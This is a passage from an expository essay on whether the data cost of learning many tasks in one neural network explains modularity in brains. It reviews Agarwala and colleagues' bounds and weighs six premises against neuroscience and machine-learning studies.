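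Agarwala and colleagues' guarantees are for the lazy regime. They also cover the more extreme case in which the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and SGD trains only the output weights. The bounds on data therefore apply even when no hidden unit can become specialised during training.

### How many examples does a function need?

Arora and colleagues proved that after training on n examples, the average error on new inputs is at most about

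√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n),

where y lists the correct answers and H is the table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs. The width of the network does not appear in the formula. The quantity yᵀH⁻¹y is small when similar inputs have similar answers and large when they have conflicting ones. If it stays below some number M for a given function however many examples we draw, then on the order of M/ε² examples are enough to reach an error of ε. M is in effect the price of the function.

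They worked out this price for linear functions, quadratic functions and a few others. Agarwala and colleagues extended the method to analytic functions, which are functions that a power series can express:

g(y) = a₀ + a₁y + a₂y² + …

To find the price, replace every coefficient with its absolute value:

g̃(y) = |a₀| + |a₁|y + |a₂|y² + …

Let w be a fixed list of weights of length b, and let x have length 1. By their Theorem 1, a sufficiently wide network trained with SGD can learn the function g(w · x) to error ε from

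n = O( (b g̃′(b) + g̃(0))² / ε² )

examples. Here g̃′ is the derivative of g̃, and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of".

If g(y) = 1 − 2y + 3y² and b = 1, then g̃(y) = 1 + 2y + 3y². Its derivative is 2 + 6y, so g̃′(1) = 8 and g̃(0) = 1. The numerator of the bound is therefore (8 + 1)² = 81. For an error of 0.1, the bound is 81/0.1² = 8,100 examples, times a constant not specified in the theorem. The minus sign in g doesn't affect the bound, because g̃ uses the absolute values of the coefficients.

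The bound on the number of training examples includes a factor that grows with the power, and grows much faster when the inputs are large. For y¹⁰, the factor is 100 when b = 1 but about 100 million when b = 2. The bound is therefore lower for functions that change gently than for those that change sharply, which matters later for the functions that switch between tasks.

Prices combine in a way that resembles ordinary calculus. For a product and for a function of a function,

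√M(g × h) = g̃′(1)h̃(1) + g̃(1)h̃′(1) + g̃(0)h̃(0),

√M(g(h)) = g̃′(h̃(1)) h̃′(1) + g̃(h̃(0)).

Multiplying the example function by h(y) = y gives √M = 8 × 1 + 6 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 14. Expanding the product to y − 2y² + 3y³ and applying Theorem 1 directly gives the same result, since 1 + 4 + 9 = 14.

Agarwala and colleagues tested whether the theory predicts the results of real training, using Newton's law of gravitation. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 5 million simulated examples, in which between 5 and 400 bodies pulled on a target. The theory predicts that a kind of network corresponding to the Gaussian kernel, a popular older measure of similarity, will do worse than ReLU networks, and it did. With around 400 bodies, its error was above 50% of the range of forces, while the ReLU networks still did well. The proof for ReLU networks requires an extra constant input to handle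 odd powers, but contrary to expectation, adding that input made little difference in practice, so the requirement may only be an artefact of the proof.

### Turning many tasks into one function

The step from one function to many tasks uses indicators. An indicator Iᵢ(c) equals 1 when c is the code for task i and 0 when it is the code for any other task. The combined function is then

g(c; x) = I₁(c)f₁(x) + I₂(c)f₂(x) + … + Iₖ(c)fₖ(x).

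On an input with the code for task 2, every term except f₂(x) vanishes.

Suppose there are two tasks and the code is a single number, +1 or −1. The indicators are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. If task 1 is to report the input x₁ and task 2 is to report x₂, the combined function is

g = ½(1 + c)x₁ + ½(1 − c)x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½c(x₁ − x₂).

In the form on the right, neither term belongs to a single task. A network can compute g without having one part for x₁ and another for x₂.

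We can calculate M for g from the rules above. Leaving aside the rescaling that gives every input length 1, g̃(y) = y + y², so √M = 1 + 2 = 3 and M = 9. Each task on its own has M = 1. The bound for learning both together is 9, compared with a total of 2 for learning them separately. The bound of 9 is an upper limit, so the network may need fewer examples.

The calculation is the same whether or not the tasks are similar. Because it uses absolute values, it already covers the worst way the terms could combine, so the difficulty of learning a sum grows in a controlled way even when the tasks conflict.

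The restriction to analytic functions matters, however, because without it the sum of two easily learned functions can be hard to learn. Agarwala and colleagues construct such a pair. One function outputs a secret key together with a scrambled message, and the other outputs the negative of the key together with the same scrambled message. Each is easy to learn because its output reveals the key. When we add them, the key cancels and only the scrambled message remains.

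For analytic tasks, most of the extra cost comes from the indicators, and it depends on the form of the task code:

| How the input marks the task | Bound on the data needed |
|---|---|
| Well-separated clusters of codes, k tasks | poly(k/ε) × the sum for the separate tasks |
| Decision tree of depth h over d yes/no code values | O(dʰ/ε²) × the sum for the separate tasks |
| Decision tree of depth h with margin γ at each decision | exp(O(h log(1/ε)/γ²)) × the sum for the separate tasks |
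| Simple program of fixed depth, up to k branches at each step | k to the power poly(log(k/ε)) |

The notation poly(k/ε) stands for some fixed power of k/ε.

### Codes in separate clusters

An exact indicator jumps from 0 to 1, which no power series can express. Agarwala and colleagues replaced it with a smooth S-shaped curve and kept only the first terms of the curve's power series. The resulting polynomial is close to 1 near a task's own code and close to 0 near the codes of all other tasks.

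The indicators for the other tasks are close to 0 but not exactly 0, so each of those tasks adds a small error to the answer. To keep the total of these errors below ε, each indicator has to be accurate to about ε/k. The resources needed for that accuracy grow as a power of k/ε, as long as the clusters stay a fixed distance apart. This gives Theorem 2, the main positive result about unrelated tasks.

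The introduction to *One Network Fits All?* describes this result more strongly than the theorem warrants. It puts the data requirement at simply the sum of the requirements for the individual tasks, but Theorem 2 multiplies that sum by poly(k/ε). The formal version in the appendix has a further factor:

M ≤ p × poly(k/ε) × (6/r)ᵖ × Σ f̃ⱼ(1),

where p is the highest power in any task function and r is the distance between cluster centres. Because r is less than 1/6, the ratio 6/r is more than 36, and for cubic task functions (6/r)ᵖ is over 46,000.

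The theorem does not specify the power of k/ε either. With 1,000 tasks and a target error of 0.1, k/ε is 10,000, so the multiplier would be 10,000 if the power were one and a trillion if it were three. Theorem 2 therefore rules out the need for examples growing exponentially with the number of tasks, which would make the learnability explanation compelling, but it leaves room for a polynomial penalty large enough to matter to an animal with limited experience. Separate networks that received data already sorted by task would need only the sum of the examples each task requires. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) reports tasks on which a modular network needed fewer examples.

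### Codes that form a decision tree

A decision tree identifies the task through a series of questions, each about one part of the code. Each answer determines the next question. After h questions the tree reaches a leaf, which specifies the task, so a full tree of depth h distinguishes 2ʰ tasks.

Suppose the code consists of d values, each +1 or −1. For a question about value cⱼ, the factor is (1 + cⱼcⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)/2, which is 1 if cⱼ matches cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾, the value on the path to task i, and 0 if it doesn't. The indicator for task i is the product of the h factors along its path.

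Rescaling the inputs makes this product hard to learn. A list of d values of ±1 has length √d, so each value is divided by √d to give the list length 1. Each factor in the product then has to multiply its value by √d to undo this. Over h factors, these multiplications come to dʰᐟ², and the measure of difficulty is the square of that, roughly dʰ.

For d = 10 and h = 10, there are 1,024 tasks and the multiplier is 10¹⁰. If each task took 1,000 examples to learn alone, the sum would be about a million examples, and the bound for the combined function would be about 10¹⁶ examples, before multiplying by 1/ε².

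This example shows how loose the bound can be. A ten-value code has only 1,024 possible settings, so a program could sort the examples by code and train a separate learner on each group, using roughly the sum of the examples each group needs. The proof does not show that one network would need anything like 10¹⁶ examples, but it does not guarantee that far fewer would be enough. Changing the codes would help much more than changing the network. Agarwala and colleagues note that replacing a compact code with somewhat longer random codes keeps the tasks well separated, so the polynomial bound for clusters applies.

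Theorem 4 covers trees whose questions compare some combination of the inputs with a threshold, such as "is this measurement above 0.3?" It assumes a margin γ, a gap around each threshold that contains no inputs. For a fixed margin and target error, the amount of data required is polynomial in the number of tasks. Halving γ multiplies the exponent by four, so narrow margins require far more data. The theorem is compatible with the larger bound for yes/no codes because, after rescaling, a single value in a code of length d has a margin of 2/√d, which shrinks as the code gets longer.

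### Would modules avoid the cost of a hidden code?

Agarwala and colleagues also proved a lower bound for trees. The bound depends on a well-known problem called learning a sparse parity with noise. The learner sees strings of d random bits, each labelled with whether the number of 1s in h secret positions is odd. The positions are the same for every string, but 10% of the labels are wrong. The learner has to find the positions.

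A decision tree of depth h can compute the secret rule by testing each secret bit in turn. The "task" at each leaf is trivial, since the answer there is the same for every input, either odd or even. The only difficulty is finding which bits of the code matter.

Researchers conjecture that when h is much smaller than d, every algorithm for this puzzle needs a running time or a number of examples that grows like d raised to a power proportional to h. Several cryptographic systems rely on related assumptions. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm beats this growth. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) still treats the wider problem of noisy parity as a central hard case in learning theory and cryptography.

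If the conjecture is true, the lower bound applies to every learner, including modular ones. A gating network would have to find the secret bits before it could send each example to the right expert. A modular system avoids this bound only if someone labels the tasks or sorts the data for it. But a monolithic network could use the same labels as a well-separated task code, and the polynomial bound of Theorem 2 would then apply to it, so the advantage comes from the labels rather than the modules.

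The informal version of Theorem 3 overstates the lower bound by referring only to examples, whereas the formal version, Theorem 14, refers to "time or examples". *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that about h log d examples contain enough information to identify the secret bits. With d = 1,000 and h = 10, that is on the order of a hundred examples, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten positions to check, so the obstacle is computing time rather than a shortage of data. The conjecture does not cover the case where d and h are both 10, because it requires h to be much smaller than d.

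If the answers contain no noise, a learner can find the secret bits quickly by solving a system of linear equations, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Gradient descent cannot easily do this, because it works with averages over examples, which obscure the exact pattern. Barak and colleagues cite a lower bound for gradient descent with a constant level of noise. The bound holds for "any architecture" and again grows like dʰ, up to a constant in the exponent.

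Undivided networks can come close to this limit. Barak and colleagues trained 15 configurations of small networks on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two to four secret positions. Given a suitable learning rate, every configuration solved every version of the puzzle in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly as the lower bound predicts, although the growth became worse on longer strings. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) later proved that a network can match the corresponding bound with sign SGD, a variant that uses only whether each weight's slope is positive or negative. Dividing the network could therefore save a gradient-based learner relatively little on this puzzle. These networks succeeded by learning new hidden features, so they were in the rich regime, which the theory behind Agarwala and colleagues' upper bounds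 does not cover.

### Simple programs

A decision tree only selects a task. Agarwala and colleagues also considered small programs arranged as trees, in which each step operates on the results of the steps below it. A step can add or multiply, look up an entry in a table, choose between branches, run a database query, or apply one function to the output of another.

Theorem 5 bounds the number of examples needed to learn such programs when their depth is fixed. In the paper's example, a program uses a database of k people to check whether two people share a postcode, calculate the distance between two people's homes, and find the average income in a postcode. One network can learn this program to within a target error ε if the number of examples is (k/ε) raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε). As ε shrinks, this number grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε, but much more slowly than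 an exponential in 1/ε.

Depth is the main limit. A program of depth h can compute a parity over 2ʰ bits, which is 32 bits at depth 5 and 1,024 at depth 10. The number of examples SGD needs to learn such a parity grows exponentially with the number of bits, and therefore doubly exponentially with depth. If noisy parity is as hard as researchers believe, the time or number of examples that every other learning method needs grows similarly.

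### What the experiments tested

Agarwala and colleagues trained two-layer networks on three kinds of combined task. In the cluster experiment, the inputs came from well-separated Gaussian clusters (round clouds of points) in 50 dimensions. Each cluster had its own rule for dividing its points into two classes, either a linear boundary or a small random network with ten hidden units. The paper gives the trained network's width as "50k" hidden units, which would usually mean 50,000 but may mean 50 per cluster, because k is also the number of clusters.

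Accuracy changed only slightly as the number of clusters rose to as many as 1,000. For the linear rules, there was "a modest increase in the required number of samples", according to the appendix. These results are far better than the worst case Theorem 2 allows, and they are the paper's most direct evidence that unrelated tasks can share a network without losing much accuracy or needing many more samples. However, the clusters were very well separated, which is the easiest case for a shared network.

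In the tree experiment, each leaf had its own random polynomial of degree 4 in four variables. The network had 32 hidden units per leaf, so its width doubled with each extra level, and it trained on 64 to 512 examples per leaf. Accuracy rose with the margin, and the amount of data needed for a given error followed the pattern in Theorem 4. Every code variable in these trees affected the choice of leaf, so the network never had to pick out a few relevant variables from many irrelevant ones, the task that makes the lower-bound puzzle hard.

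The database experiment used the Penn World Table, which has 11,830 rows of economic data. Each query set one to five conditions and asked for the sum, minimum or maximum of import price levels over the rows that met them. After training on 16,384 queries, the network's predictions explained between 91.9% and 94.8% of the variance in the answers to new queries (the test R-squared). Accuracy did not fall steadily as conditions were added. The median number of rows behind each answer fell from 21 with one condition to 3 with five, which may have offset some of the added difficulty.

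None of these experiments trained a modular network on the same data, so they show that a single network can learn many tasks, but not how it compares with a modular one. Agarwala and colleagues note that a two-stage method gets nearly perfect accuracy on the linear clusters by first finding the clusters and then fitting a classifier in each. They find the single network's success notable because nobody had to design that first stage.

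### The claim about brains

Agarwala and colleagues concluded from these results that the time and data needed to learn many tasks in one network are "insufficient to explain the modularity observed in biological neural networks", if those networks learn in a way similar to SGD.

The theorems support that conclusion best for tasks with clearly separated codes, where the resources needed for learning grow polynomially. For hidden codes, learning can require enormous resources, but the lower bound suggests that modules alone would not remove this difficulty. The theorems do not prove in either case that a modular network would have no advantage, and the paper's results are compatible with a modular network needing polynomially less data.

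They also accepted that modules could have benefits unrelated to learnability. A modular network might use less energy and computation, since only part of it has to run for any given input, and it might be easier to interpret, since each part would have a clearer role. They left open whether a monolithic network has to develop modular parts, each performing a simple computation that researchers could identify.

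## Does the proof tell us anything about brains?

Agarwala and colleagues made one condition explicit, that brains learn in a way similar to SGD, but their conclusion about brains depends on other assumptions too. The full argument starts from the theorem that one wide network can learn many clearly marked tasks from an amount of data that grows polynomially with the number of tasks. It then needs six premises:

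1. The cortex learns by something close to SGD.
2. An animal meets its tasks mixed together, rather than one after another.
3. The animal performs one task at a time.
4. Very wide networks trained in the lazy regime, where hidden features barely change, are a fair model of the cortex.
5. An animal can collect a polynomial amount of data within its lifetime.
6. Learning explains modules only if animals could not learn without them.

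If all six are true, learning does not explain why brains are modular. The first five concern whether an undivided brain could learn everything an animal has to learn. The sixth, which is the weakest, connects that question to why brains are modular.

### Premise 1: the cortex learns by something close to SGD

In backpropagation, every unit receives its own error signal. Brains also have a cruder kind of feedback, in which neuromodulators such as dopamine send the same signal to large groups of neurons at once. The neuroscientist Mark Harnett told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2026 that learning from such a signal works but is inefficient, because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal".

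A short calculation shows how inefficient it can be. Suppose each of N neurons varies its activity slightly at random on every trial, and the only feedback is the change in the total error:

ΔE = g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … + g_N ξ_N.

Here ξᵢ is the random variation in neuron i, and gᵢ is that neuron's effect on the error. Multiplying ΔE by one neuron's variation and averaging over many trials gives an estimate of that neuron's g, because the other neurons' contributions cancel out. But on any single trial, those contributions together are much larger than the neuron's own. If all the effects are of similar size, the estimate takes about N trials to become reliable, where N is the number of neurons.

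Engineers call this method node perturbation. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) reports the same proportional growth. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) cites a finding that the method needed 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation, although improved versions were orders of magnitude faster.

The theorems require very wide networks, and with broadcast feedback, wider networks need more trials to learn. Splitting 1,000 neurons into ten parts, each with its own reward signal, would cut the number of trials roughly tenfold. The learnability explanation would therefore be much more plausible if the cortex learned only from broadcast signals.

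There is now evidence that cortical neurons receive more specific signals. Such signals are hard to find because researchers rarely know which neurons should become more active for an animal to do better. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by choosing which neurons would control the task. In each mouse, they picked two groups of four or five neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain. The difference in activity between the groups rotated a striped pattern on a screen, and the mouse earned a reward when the pattern reached a target angle, so activity in one group helped the mouse earn the reward while activity in the other hindered it. Because the two groups were intermingled, a signal broadcast to that patch of cortex would have reached both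 equally.

The researchers compared activity in each neuron's cell body with activity in its distant dendrites, the branches where feedback from other brain areas is thought to arrive. While the error was falling, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were more active than expected from the activity in their cell bodies, and those of the harmful neurons were less active. While the error was rising, the pattern reversed. The researchers saw this in all six mice. When they activated inhibitory cells that quieten these dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

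This is good evidence for neuron-specific feedback, but it doesn't show that the brain uses backpropagation. The signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also leave open whether the signals change synapses or only contribute to the computation under way. The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, so the experiment doesn't show how the right signal would reach neurons several steps away from the outcome. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* shows that this is possible in simulation, with a network that trains several layers using error signals it computes locally in model dendrites.

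Another theory does without a separate error channel. It holds that synapses compare activity at two moments, first when the brain makes a prediction and then when the outcome arrives:

Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻,

where x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, a minus marks the prediction and a plus marks the outcome. If both activities rise from 1 to 2, the synapse strengthens by 4 − 1 = 3. If they fall from 2 to 1, it weakens by 3, and if they stay at 2, it doesn't change. Under the older Hebbian theory, in which joint activity strengthens a synapse, steady high activity should have the largest effect.

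In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested this on slices of mouse brain by changing the activity on both sides of a synapse halfway through a 200-millisecond window. A rise in activity strengthened the synaptic response by 42%, and a fall weakened it by 27%. Steady activity, low or high, produced no net change. The result fits the theory closely, but the slices came from the hippocampus rather than the cortex. It also does not show whether a living brain supplies the predictions and outcomes that the rule requires.

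The evidence against backpropagation in the brain comes mainly from human brain recordings. Backpropagation starts at the output and works back towards the input, so a brain that used it in a layered way should show error-related activity in high-level visual areas before early ones. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*. They used the gradients that backpropagation computes in an image model called DINOv3 to predict the brain activity of people viewing thousands of photographs. The gradients did predict it, even after the researchers accounted for the model's ordinary activity. But the gradients from all layers matched the brain best at the same moment, and those from deep layers matched early visual areas best, the reverse of what was expected.

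Raugel and colleagues concluded that brains and deep networks probably learn by fundamentally different mechanisms. That is a strong conclusion to draw from people looking at pictures, because nobody knows what error, if any, their brains were reducing, and the gradients of DINOv3's training objective may be the wrong ones to look for. The correlation behind the spatial reversal was also weak (r = −0.27). The study is stronger evidence against an orderly backward sweep through the visual areas than against error-driven learning in general.

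Learning may not need to follow a gradient. Real synapses can respond to the same local signals in opposite ways, with no obvious coordination. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, imitated this by reversing the sign of the gradient update for some of a network's neurons, which produces a learning rule that is not gradient descent on any objective. In suitable architectures, the network still reached the same solutions, sometimes faster, as long as the share of reversed neurons stayed below a threshold. Above it, learning could become chaotic and fail. Brains may also depart from gradient descent in other ways. Vaccar, in *Does the brain learn in the same way that machines learn?*, describes a 2021 review that found several learning processes at work even in simple tasks, along with large changes in neural activity unrelated to the task.

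Premise 1 can hold despite most of this because the theorems require less than backpropagation. They also cover networks in which only the output weights change. Each output neuron in such a network needs its own error signal, but nothing has to travel backwards through the layers. Signals like those Francioni and colleagues found would be enough if they change synapses. This weak form of the premise is plausible, but nobody has established it.

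### Premise 2: tasks arrive mixed together

In the theorems, SGD draws its examples from all the tasks at once, whereas an animal may practise one skill for months before moving on to another.

The two-example network from the previous section shows the difference. Its inputs are 60 degrees apart, their correct answers are +1 and −1, and a training step on either one moves the other's output a third as far. Mixed training reduces both errors together. Suppose instead that the network trains on the first example alone until its output reaches +1, which raises the second output to 1/3. The network then trains on the second example alone until that output reaches −1. The second output has fallen by 4/3, so the first falls by a third of that, from 1 to 0.56.

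So the network has partly forgotten the first task. If it returns to that task, it recovers, and the second output is then wrong by only 4/27, or about 0.15. Each further switch causes a third as much error as the one before. In this simple case the network can eventually learn both tasks when they come in blocks, but until then it performs badly after every switch.

Forgetting can be far worse in networks with many tasks and heavily shared weights. Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid loss of an earlier task when a network trains on a later one alone. *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* attributes this loss partly to networks' tendency to spread information about a task over many units and connections, which makes new learning likely to disturb it.

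Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, tested whether modules reduce this forgetting. Their simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous. Four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous, appeared in summer, and a different four appeared in winter. Each season lasted five days, and an animal met every food in season once a day. A lifetime had three summers and three winters, so remembering the summer foods through the winter gave an animal an advantage when summer returned. The program reassigned the poisons at random for every lifetime, so animals could not inherit the answers.

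Each animal's brain was a small network with separate inputs for summer and winter foods and two more for reward and punishment. Some of its neurons acted as neuromodulators, which turned learning up or down in particular connections. Ellefsen and colleagues evolved the wiring in 200 runs of 20,000 generations each. They selected for performance alone in 100 runs, and for both performance and few connections in the other 100. A perfect score is 1, and an animal that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5.

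| Median result | Selection for performance alone | Selection for performance and few connections |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Number of connections | 82 | 35.5 |
| Modularity score (Q) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Performance with memory wiped after each season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Performance without neuromodulators | 0.70 | 0.72 |

In the most informative runs, the program reset the learned weights at every change of season, so no network could benefit from remembering. The gap between the two groups disappeared. For networks selected on performance alone, the reset raised the score from 0.78 to 0.91, which suggests that old learning had been interfering with new learning. The networks with few connections did slightly worse with the reset.

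This is strong evidence that selection for few connections reduced forgetting, but weaker evidence that modules were the reason. The number of connections fell by more than half while the modularity score rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, and Ellefsen and colleagues could not rule out that sparse wiring itself was responsible. The module they identified most clearly contained the reward and punishment inputs and controlled learning elsewhere, rather than specialising in summer or winter. It appeared in 31% of the runs with a connection cost and 4% of those without.

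Modular wiring alone was not enough either. Networks that evolved with a connection cost but without neuromodulators had a higher modularity score, 0.33, and still performed poorly. To protect an old skill, a network has to be able to stop learning in the part that stores it.

Defenders of premise 2 can answer that a brain might mix the tasks itself. A network forgets much less if it rehearses old examples while learning new ones. Ellefsen and colleagues doubt that this scales, since the learner has to store the old associations and choose which to rehearse. They think it is more biologically plausible to have two networks, one for early processing and one for long-term storage. If brains rehearse in some such way, they could mix tasks during learning even though the world presents them in blocks.

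The premise is also more realistic for some tasks than for others. An infant may see faces, objects and rooms and hear speech within the same hour, so forgetting between blocks of training is a poor explanation for why those abilities have separate regions. It is a more plausible explanation for skills that people learn years apart. The theorems don't count against it in those cases, because they bound how much data a network needs when data from different tasks arrive mixed together.

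### Premise 3: the animal performs one task at a time

Agarwala and colleagues' network never has to perform two tasks together, but animals often do several things at once. In 2017 Sebastian Musslick and co-authors studied networks with separate outputs for different tasks. They found that sharing hidden units made learning faster but limited how many tasks the network could perform together.

Suppose an object has a colour and a shape, and a person can report either one by speaking or by pointing. That makes four tasks. An efficient network has one group of hidden units for colour and one for shape, and each group feeds both the speech output and the pointing output. Let red be +1 and green −1, and let a circle be +1 and a square −1.

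The network is now shown a red square and has to name the colour while pointing to the shape. The correct outputs are +1 for speech and −1 for pointing. Both groups of hidden units have to be active, and both feed the two outputs, so each output receives +1 − 1 = 0, which is wrong for both tasks. A network with four groups, one for each task, can activate just the two it needs and produce +1 and −1. The two networks do equally well on one task at a time.

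The separate groups take longer to train. In the economical network, every colour trial trains the same colour group, however the person responds. In the divided network, each group learns only from its own task, so it gets half as much training from the same number of trials.

Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, asked when the extra practice is worthwhile. In their model, a learner earns 1 point for each correct task but loses some of the reward if it has to do tasks in sequence. Suppose every trial requires two tasks, and a task done after the other earns only half a point. A fully trained shared network, which does them in sequence, then earns 1.5 points per trial, and a fully trained divided one, which does them together, earns 2. Suppose also that each network earns nothing until it masters the tasks, which takes 200 trials with shared units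 and 600 with separate ones. Over 1,000 trials, the shared network earns 800 × 1.5 = 1,200 points and the divided one 400 × 2 = 800. Their totals are equal at 1,800 trials, and by 3,000 the divided network is ahead by 4,800 to 4,200.

Sagiv and colleagues simulated a learner that chose shared units over a wide range of conditions, giving up better long-term performance for faster early learning. Their model assumes that shared units learn faster, so it shows the consequences of that assumption but adds no evidence for it. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deep image-processing networks that learned more complex tasks.

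Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) proved in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* that the maximum number of tasks a network can perform at once grows in proportion to its size. But the number it can expect to manage in an unpredictable environment grows far more slowly, and even modest sharing between tasks limits it severely.

A network with separate pathways can perform a new combination of tasks without extra training. An undivided network could instead learn each combination as a new task with its own code. This might preserve the premise, but the number of combinations soon becomes a problem, since 100 tasks form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

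Premise 3 is therefore false for much of what animals do, and this provides a reason for modules that the theorems don't cover. But this reason differs from the learnability explanation and even conflicts with it, since the separate pathways learn more slowly and their benefit comes later, in performance. It also implies that brains should separate tasks they have to perform at the same time, such as walking and watching for danger, more than tasks they can do one at a time.

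### Premise 4: wide, lazy networks are a fair model of the cortex

Agarwala and colleagues' first theorem requires the number of hidden units to grow as some power of the number of training examples. Each hidden unit also receives every input, unlike a neuron in the cortex, so even a very large brain differs from the networks in the proof.

The lazy regime may matter more than the size. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares a divided and an undivided network in both regimes. The task, taken from an experiment with people, is to match six plants to positions on a dial. Each plant has a summer position and a winter position, separated by a fixed angle. Task A uses one set of plants and one angle. Task B uses new plants and an angle that is the same, slightly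 different or very different. The learner trains on A, then on B, and then returns to A.

The undivided network had 50 recurrent units, which feed their activity back to one another. The divided one had two modules of 25 units, one receiving the plants from task A and the other those from task B, and the modules shared output weights. The researchers multiplied all the starting weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2. Large starting weights produced lazy training, in which the activity of the hidden units varied in many independent directions, while small ones produced rich training, in which it varied in only a few.

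Both networks learned A and B well in both regimes. In the lazy regime, they remembered A about equally well after learning B. In the rich regime, the divided network forgot little, while the undivided network forgot much more, especially when the angles were very different. The divided network's internal activity also reflected the similarity of the tasks more clearly, with patterns that overlapped for similar tasks and were nearly independent for dissimilar ones.

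The researchers built in some of this advantage by sending each task's plants to a separate module. Training on B therefore could not change the recurrent weights that served A, and only the shared output weights could cause forgetting. More surprisingly, the undivided network did just as well in the lazy regime without this protection. This is probably because when activity can vary in many directions, two tasks rarely need the same ones, much as two inputs at right angles did not interfere in the earlier kernel example.

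If brains learn in the rich regime, the theorems do not guarantee that an undivided brain could learn its tasks, and a result from lazy networks may understate the value of modules. Korte and colleagues cite evidence from people that fits the rich regime, including overlapping patterns for similar tasks and more separate ones for dissimilar tasks. But their undivided network learned both tasks in the rich regime, though it trained on them in sequence and had trouble retaining the first. The experiment therefore shows that modules can be valuable when premises 2 and 4 both fail, but not that an undivided network in the rich regime would struggle with mixed tasks. Rich training also often needs less data than lazy training.

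The study also has limits. Changing the starting weights alters training in several ways at once, so the number of directions may not be what matters. And the study used only two tasks with six plants each, which is far less than a person learns in a lifetime.

### Premise 5: an animal can afford a polynomial cost

In the theorem for clearly marked tasks, the data needed is multiplied by some power of k/ε (the number of tasks divided by the target error), but the theorem does not specify which power. Computer scientists usually count this polynomial growth as manageable, but an animal has a limited number of waking hours to learn in.

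Suppose an animal has to learn 100 tasks, each of which would take 1,000 examples alone, to an error of 0.1. The separate tasks need 100,000 examples in total, and k/ε is 1,000. Leaving out the other factors in the theorem, we can convert the bound into time by assuming one useful example per second, 16 hours a day:

| Power of k/ε | Examples | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 100,000 | Under 2 days |
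| 1 | 100 million | About 5 years |
| 2 | 100 billion | About 4,800 years |

A person would have time for the first two, a mouse only for the first, and no animal for the third. The theorem covers all three cases, so it cannot by itself show whether an undivided brain would have enough time. If the brain used a less efficient learning rule that needed 100 times as many training steps, the five years would become nearly 500, unless it could reuse each experience many times.

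These figures are upper limits, and the penalty in Agarwala and colleagues' cluster experiment was far smaller. If that result carried over to animals, an undivided brain could easily tolerate the penalty. But the tasks in the experiment were easy to tell apart, and animals don't receive a task code. They have to work out what a situation calls for from cues such as place, smell or hunger. Those cues may separate the tasks well, since a forest differs from a burrow in thousands of ways, but how well they do so depends on the animal's world and can't be determined by a theorem.

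There is also a problem with testing only whether an undivided brain could learn fast enough. An animal that takes twice as long as its neighbours to learn which berries are poisonous might still learn in time, but it would run more risk. Natural selection could favour modules for that modest reduction in risk, even if undivided brains could learn everything they needed.

### Premise 6: learning explains modules only if they are necessary

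Even if modules are not necessary for learning, learning could still help explain why they evolved, because evolution can favour traits that are useful but not strictly necessary. To show that learning played no part in the evolution of modules, one would have to show that modules give no useful advantage in learning, and none of the theorems does that.

Learning could also produce modules that give no advantage. If SGD found the divided solution to the two-lights problem in 90 runs out of 100, for example, learning would explain why most of the trained networks have specialised parts, however easily an undivided network could learn the problem.

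The theorems cannot rule this out, partly because hidden units can hardly specialise in the lazy regime. Training that reshapes the hidden units could behave quite differently, and experiments are needed to find out whether it tends to produce specialised parts.

If a learner trained by something like SGD can easily tell its tasks apart, meets them mixed together and performs them one at a time, the amount of data it needs does not have to grow exponentially with the number of tasks. This holds even if the tasks are unrelated and the network has no built-in divisions. We therefore cannot infer that a brain must have modules merely because it learns many different things. Learning may still explain modular brains, but the explanation has to identify a more specific benefit of modules, such as a smaller data requirement or better protection of old skills, or show that learning produces modules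 even when it doesn't need them.

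## When does a modular network need less data or training time?

Some networks with modules learn from far fewer examples than undivided ones, and others finish training sooner. The apparent conflict with Agarwala and colleagues, whose theorems limit how much harder learning becomes when many tasks are combined, may come from differences in setup. Several of these results concern a single task made of many parts, and in most of the experiments the researchers told the network how to divide the problem.

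### Modules that see only part of the input

Adding a variable to a problem can greatly increase the data needed to solve it. Suppose ten evenly spaced values are enough to determine a smooth function of one variable. An arbitrary function of six variables then requires values at a million (10⁶) combinations. If the function is a sum of six functions, one for each variable, it requires only 60 values. Adding a seventh variable increases the requirement to ten million values for the arbitrary function and to 70 for the sum.

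Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, built a theory around targets of this kind:

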